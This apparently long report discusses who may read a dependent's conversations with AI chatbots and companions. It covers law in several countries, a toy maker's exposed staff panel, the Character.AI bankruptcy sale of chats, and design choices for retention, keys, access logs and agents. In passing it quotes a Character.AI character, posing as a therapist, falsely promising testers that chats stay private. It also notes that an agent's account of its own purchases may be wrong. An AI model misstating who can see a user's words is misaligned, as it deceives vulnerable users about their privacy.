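The model law predates today's chatbots and doesn't mention them, so whether their logs count as messages depends on its definitions. To be protected content, a record must reveal the substance of an electronic communication that the user sent or received, be unavailable to the public, and be held by a company that offers the public a communication service or remote computing. The definition of an electronic communication, which comes from federal law, covers almost any transfer of writing or data and doesn't require a human at the other end.

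On that reading, a typed conversation with a chatbot is protected, because the man sends and receives words and a company that offers computing to the public stores them. The opposing argument is that the law protects messages a company carries between other people, and a chatbot company is itself the recipient. Its log may then be closer to a form filled in on a website, which falls under other digital records.

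The text allows either reading, but under the second, a son with general authority could read everything his father had confided to a chatbot but not his father's emails to a plumber. Since the stricter rule is meant to protect what people say in private, providers and courts would do better to treat chatbot logs as message content.

The federal definition puts communications that carry a human voice in a separate category, so the audio from the man's speaker might fall outside the model law's protected content even if typed chats fall inside it. Giving his recorded voice less protection than the same words typed would be absurd, but an American family whose relative uses a voice companion can't be sure the law has dealt with this.

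Families can avoid most of this uncertainty by planning ahead. A power of attorney could explicitly grant or refuse access to AI conversations. The model law also recognises online tools, which let a user tell the company directly who may see his records. If he can change that instruction at any time, it overrides a conflicting one in his power of attorney. If the makers of AI companions offered such a tool, he could use it to let his daughter, but not his son, see his conversations.

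### Health-privacy law and suspected abuse

The main health-privacy law in the United States, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most health-care providers, and companies that handle patients' information for them. It usually doesn't cover an AI companion that a daughter buys in a shop, even if her father tells it about his heart. If his clinic supplies the same companion and receives reports from it, the maker is probably handling patient information for the clinic, in which case HIPAA applies.

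Where HIPAA applies, a person with legal authority to make someone's health-care decisions can generally see the records relevant to that role, as the patient could. Parents can usually see their children's records this way, with exceptions such as records of care that a minor can lawfully consent to alone. Other relatives have no right to the records, but a clinic may tell someone who helps with a patient's care what she needs to know to help. If the patient can't agree or object, the clinic can use its professional judgement to decide whether sharing is in his interests. A nurse could tell the 78-year-old's daughter that he has missed his tablets without showing her his conversations.

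HIPAA also has an exception for suspected abuse, neglect or endangerment, which COPPA's review rule lacks. A clinic may decline to recognise someone as the patient's representative if it reasonably believes that he has abused or neglected the patient or may do so, or that recognising him could endanger the patient. It must also decide, using professional judgement, that recognising him isn't in the patient's best interests. The clinic doesn't have to prove the abuse, and the exception protects children as well as adults.

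This would help Amara, the invented 14-year-old who feared her father, if she had spoken to a chatbot run by her doctor's surgery. HIPAA would not apply if she had used a general chatbot. Her father would have no right under COPPA to demand the record, because she is over 12, but the company would have no legal test for deciding whether to alert him. HIPAA's test would be a good one to borrow, though it relies on the judgement of professionals who can meet the patient, which the company's reviewers can't do.

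### The two cases under these rules

The 15-year-old's mother has little legal claim to the record in any of these countries. In the United States, her daughter is too old for COPPA, and any safety alerts from ChatGPT depend mainly on the company's choices. In Britain, the right to a copy belongs to the girl, who is probably mature enough to use it herself, and she should see a clear sign if her mother can monitor her. In China, the mother could expect safety alerts and an overview of use if the chatbot counted as offering continuing emotional interaction, but the rules might not cover it if it is a study tool. A covered service wouldn't need the mother's consent, because the girl is over 13.

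For the 78-year-old, much depends on a document that his family may not have read since he signed it. If he lives in England, his son needs a welfare power to make decisions about ordinary conversations, and can use it only for decisions his father can't make. In most American states, the son would want the document to mention message content expressly. The son has the same authority if he lives abroad, though he may know less about what his father would want. In China, the son might get a call in an emergency if his father had named him as a contact.

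If the companion's history is in an app on his daughter's phone, she can read it without having to prove any authority to do so. English law might well protect her when she checks what the companion told her father about his medication. Reading about an old love affair in Valparaíso would be much harder to describe as an act of care.

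## How to store conversations and control access to them

The 78-year-old's daughter can read last night's conversation only because the system stored it. Guardians can't view past conversations without a record like this, and even a safety alert needs one briefly so that a reviewer can judge the message. But the company's staff, an intruder, a court, or whoever buys the company could also get access to the record. In 2026, researchers found that a toy maker had left children's conversations open to strangers, and a bankrupt chatbot company put its users' chats up for sale.

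### Bondu's open staff page

Bondu makes one of the plush toys whose transcripts parents can read. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) describes how he and a colleague logged in with their ordinary Google accounts on a Bondu web page that looked like it was for parents, and got into the panel Bondu used to run the service. They could open the transcript of every conversation any child had had with the toy, tens of thousands of sessions, along with information about the children.

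The button identified the visitors, but nothing then checked whether they were entitled to see the transcripts. Engineers call these two checks authentication and authorisation. A parent's page needs both, since a father who logs in correctly should still see only his own child's transcripts.

The open page was meant for staff, so hiding transcripts from parents would not have kept strangers out. Keeping fewer transcripts would have limited the damage. A company in this position also needs a log of past visits to tell whether other strangers found the page earlier.

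### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It planned to sell its platform together with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). The sale would also include location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). Some of those users had talked about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists or doctors.

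Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that the company did not sell personal information for money (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). In November, however, it signed a $10 million contract with a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the deal depended on a court order letting users' chats move without further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and minors would lapse once the sale was complete. The buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

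Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale and asked the court at least to exclude children's conversations. They seem to have won that exclusion. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million, and said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. Adults' chat histories will move with the platform so that adults can keep using it. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, which is fair because Smirks and Pangs plans to run the service. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

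The exclusion has several gaps. Character.AI long relied on users to give their true age, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may count as an adult. The attorneys general objected to selling chats that users wrote as minors, but the announcement doesn't mention users who have since turned 18 or what will happen to the excluded chats. The buyer also gets the AI models. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that these may derive from data the company had no right to collect, and wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built them.

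The exclusion also depends only on age, so conversations in which an adult with dementia confided in a Character.AI character would move to the new owner like any other adult's.

### Keeping text, summaries or flags

A company can reduce these risks by keeping less, for example by replacing each conversation with a summary. But then nobody can check a doubtful summary against the original. Flags take up even less space, but they can do as much harm. A buyer may find a high risk score beside a girl's name and never learn that she was writing a story. A company should therefore delete a flag no later than the text that explains it.

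Companies also use the text of conversations for purposes unrelated to guardians. OpenAI's list of parental controls includes a setting that lets the company use a teenager's conversations to improve its models, which is on by default. A parent can turn it off, but the teenager can't change it while the accounts are linked. A girl who links her account so that her mother can receive alerts therefore also gives her mother control of this setting. Deleting a chat later won't remove what a model has already learned from it.

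### On the device or on a server

A phone or toy could hold the only lasting copy of a conversation, so the company would have no archive to leak or sell once its server had deleted the messages. The server would still handle each message while the AI answered it, unless the AI also ran on the device. A model small enough to run on a cheap toy is usually much weaker than one that runs on a server.

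The record would then be only as safe as the device. A mother who knows her daughter's passcode could read everything without leaving a trace, and if a toy were ruined in the bath, its record would be lost.

Safety alerts could work similarly. Software on the phone would check each message and send reviewers only the passages it flagged. The company would not need to store anything from the great majority of teenagers, because the software would never flag their messages. However, a clever teenager might disable the software, and the company would find it harder to notice what the software missed.

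### How long to keep a conversation

The retention time is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it. Suppose the 15-year-old has talked to her chatbot every night for two years. If the company keeps everything, an intruder finds about 730 conversations. He finds 90 under Curio's 90-day limit and 14 under a two-week limit. An intruder who goes unnoticed for months can still collect new conversations as they arrive, so a short limit protects her old conversations better than her new ones.

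A limit on how long conversations are kept can also be too short. An alert may reach a parent days after the conversation that prompted it, and if the company deletes text every night, she will have no record to ask about. Quick deletion also destroys evidence of what the AI said, which benefits a company that expects to be sued.

A reasonable compromise is for the company to delete ordinary conversations after about 30 days and keep any that led to an alert for longer, perhaps a year. It should tell the dependent when it has kept a conversation for this reason. Conversations that led to an alert will be the most sensitive it holds, so it should store them separately and let staff open them only for a complaint, an investigation or a court order.

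### Who can delete it

If the girl deletes a chat, it should disappear from the company's servers as well as from her screen, or the company would be misleading her. Conversations already set aside after an alert would be an exception, because someone who is grooming or threatening her might tell her to delete them. Her mother shouldn't get a notice of every deletion, since that would make tidying up look suspicious.

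A guardian's power to delete is riskier. Parents can reasonably delete a 7-year-old's conversations from a toy maker's servers. But if the 78-year-old has told his companion that his son took his money, the son could use the same power to delete the accusation. When an adult's guardian deletes a conversation, the system should hide it from that guardian and keep the original until its normal deletion date. The 78-year-old may also delete things by accident, so the companion could wait a day and ask him again before deleting them.

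Providers should also make clear what a deletion covers. If a parent turns off ChatGPT's Health feature for a teenager, OpenAI deletes the health data synced from other services but keeps the existing chats. A parent could wrongly assume that this erases everything about the teenager's health.

The Character.AI contract is a reason not to rely on deletion requests alone, because a new owner may not have to honour them. If the original company automatically deletes conversations while it is still running, fewer will be left to dispute in a bankruptcy court.

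### Who holds the key

Encryption scrambles a record so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the company holds the key, encryption protects the record from a thief who steals a disk. It does little to protect the record from someone who finds an open staff page, which unscrambles whatever it displays, or from a buyer who acquires the keys along with the company. If the family holds the key instead, encryption also protects the stored copy from those dangers, but no one can read the record if the family loses the key.

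A family also has to decide which of its members hold the key. It can use cryptography to split the key into three parts, so that any two parts open the record and one alone reveals nothing. The 15-year-old, her mother and her aunt could each hold one part. The girl could then open the record with either adult, so she could go to her aunt if she was afraid of her mother. If the girl went missing, the two adults could open it without her. The mother could not open it alone out of curiosity, though she might persuade the aunt to help.

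Few families will want to manage split keys, but a company can apply the same principle to its staff. A reviewer needs to see only the flagged passage and a little of the surrounding text, and staff who answer billing questions don't need to see any conversations.

### A record of who looked

An access record is a log of who looked at the dependent's conversations, when and why. An entry might read "Mum opened Tuesday's conversation at 9.10 p.m. Reason: alert about meals." The record should cover the company's staff as well as relatives, and the people it lists should not be able to edit it.

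The 15-year-old could check such a log. If it showed that nobody had opened her chats since March, she would have some reason to believe her mother's promise not to read them. The log would also discourage idle reading, since the mother would know her daughter could see it. But no log can record a screenshot the girl's father sent to an uncle, or someone reading over her shoulder.

The log can also endanger the dependent, because an abusive father who could read all of it would learn that the aunt had received an alert. Each guardian should therefore see only their own entries, while the dependent sees all of them on a page that the father's account can't open. He could still demand her phone, so she should be able to hide the aunt's entries from her own screen.

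A 7-year-old won't read a log of who has opened conversations, and the 78-year-old may not remember what he read in one. He could choose someone to check it once a month, perhaps the friend outside the family who would hear about money. That person would be able to see that the man's son had opened 40 conversations in a week, but not what was in them.

### Access for a reason and a limited time

Driscoll and colleagues suggest that conversations should be private by default, and that a parent who wants to see more should have to state a purpose and accept a time limit. Parents and child would agree on who sees what, when, why and for how long, and could revise the agreement later. The chatbot might help them negotiate it. If the chatbot detected something worrying, it would alert the parent and prompt a short talk with the child. The parent could then get more access if necessary, and the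 child would hear about any change. Access would return to the minimum once the concern had passed.

Applied to the conversation about Maya, the proposal might work like this:

1. On Tuesday night, a reviewer sends the girl and her mother an alert about possible skipped meals.
2. The mother talks to her, but is still worried.
3. She asks for access and gives a reason: "To find out whether she is skipping meals."
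4. The system opens conversations about food from the past fortnight, for seven days, and tells the girl.
5. After seven days, access ends unless the mother gives a new reason.

The stated reason matters only if it limits which conversations the system opens. If the mother could write "safety" and receive all of them, including the ones about the boy, the form would only slow her down. But the software that selects conversations about food will make mistakes, and the passage that would have reassured her may be in a chat it labelled "School".

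Someone also has to decide when the concern has passed. A frightened parent may never think it has, even if the teenager thinks so within days. It helps if access expires automatically, because the parent then has to renew it to keep reading, rather than remember to stop. After two or three renewals, the parent and teenager could ask a school counsellor, or another adult they both accept, whether access should continue. The chatbot would be a poor mediator, since the dispute may be about its own advice.

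Driscoll and colleagues did not test the proposal. Parents might resent having to give a reason, and a teenager might still mind having their conversations read for seven days. The mother will also remember what she read after her access ends. Even so, because a family's worries come and go, the proposal suits them better than a setting chosen once and never changed.

### Notice for a child and for someone who forgets

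A 7-year-old needs to know who can read what she says to a toy. A parent can show her by opening the app beside her, reading aloud something she told the toy yesterday, and asking, "Who can see what you tell the toy?" If she says "Only the toy," the parent should try again. A coloured light would mean little to her without this demonstration.

The toy also has to be honest about who can read its conversations. If the child whispers, "Don't tell Daddy," it should answer that Daddy can read what they say, and ask whether there is another grown-up she would like to talk to. Chatbots can get this badly wrong. Jones quotes a Character.AI character, posing as a therapist, that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

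When a user asks a question like "Will you tell my mum?", the software should look up the current settings and give the fixed reply that matches them, rather than let a language model improvise. The answer will then be true even after the mother changes a setting.

This would help the 78-year-old even more, because he could ask "Who hears this?" whenever he forgot the answer. His daughter could also put a card beside the speaker with her photograph and the words "Anna gets a message if you miss your tablets." The card would still be there in the afternoon, when he had forgotten the morning's spoken reminder. Someone would have to update it whenever the settings changed, and he might stop noticing it, so it can't replace the spoken reminder.

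### When the AI buys, books or sends

An AI agent can act as well as talk, for example by ordering shoes, booking a dentist or sending a message. There can then be two records, one of the dependent's conversations with the AI and another of the agent's actions, including what it bought, for how much, and whether anyone approved it.

OpenAI lets parents decide whether ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer tasks, may visit public websites in its own browser, for example to book a concert ticket, and whether code it runs may connect to online services. Both settings are on by default for teenagers. They are separate, so turning off network access for code doesn't turn off the browser. Linking accounts doesn't let a parent watch the teenager's activity in real time.

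There is a good case for showing guardians an AI's actions more freely than its conversations. An action can cost money, commit the dependent to a contract or affect someone else, and a guardian may be able to reverse it if they learn of it in time. Parents already see card statements without reading their children's letters. An agent can also misunderstand an instruction, and a 78-year-old who asked for "a few tins of soup" may not notice that the agent has ordered 60.

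But actions can reveal what was meant to stay private in a conversation. A pharmacy receipt may show that a 16-year-old bought a pregnancy test, and a train booking may show a violent father where his daughter is going. The record of a message can also reveal private information, because the recipient's name may itself be secret.

Guardians should see more of what an agent does than of what it says, but not all of it. They could see purchases above an agreed amount and anything that creates a debt or a subscription. Small purchases with the dependent's own money, health appointments and the contents of messages should stay private unless there is a separate sign of danger. For large payments, asking for approval beforehand is better than reporting afterwards. If the old man's agent is about to send £2,000 to a roofer he has never mentioned, someone he trusts should know first. The record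 of each transaction should come from the bank or shop's confirmation, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

### Settings for three people

The periods and amounts below are judgements that a family could reasonably change.

| | 7-year-old with a toy | 15-year-old with a chatbot | 78-year-old with a voice companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees | Her parents | Her mother, or the aunt she named if she is afraid of her mother | His daughter; a friend outside the family for worries about money |
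| What they see | The transcript | Safety alerts; related conversations only after a stated reason | Missed tablets and falls; a few lines around an alarming remark |
| When | Whenever they open the app | After a reviewer confirms the concern | The same day |
| Why | To catch bad advice from the toy | To get her help | To act on things he may forget to mention |
| For how long | 30 days, then automatic deletion | Seven days for each stated reason; ordinary chats deleted after 30 days | Seven days for the lines, 30 for the reports; the family asks him again every three months |
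| What an agent does | The toy can't buy or send anything | Purchases on the family's card above £30 | Payments above £100, before they go through |
| How the dependent knows | A parent shows her, and the toy gives true answers | She gets the same alert and can read the access record | A daily reminder, a card and a true answer whenever he asks |
| A failure it still permits | A father who hurts her reads what she told the toy about him | She hints at despair in words the software misses, and nobody hears | The companion tells him cruelly that his wife is dead, and nobody finds out |

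The 7-year-old's parents see the most, so her setting protects her least if a parent is the danger. The toy could send a disclosure of abuse to a trained reviewer and keep it out of the parents' transcript while the reviewer assesses it. But a gap in the transcript might alert an abusive parent, and American law may entitle that parent to the missing text on request.

With more access, the 15-year-old's mother would catch some of the hints that the software misses, but only if she read a great deal and recognised them, and if her daughter kept writing them. It seems better to accept that the software will miss some hints, and to make this rarer by improving the software and having the chatbot encourage the girl to talk to someone.

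The failure in the 78-year-old's case is easier to reduce without giving his daughter access to all his conversations. While he is well enough to decide, he could agree to let her read only the companion's answers when he asks about his wife. She would learn how often he asks, which he might have preferred to keep private, but she could correct a cruel answer before he heard it again.
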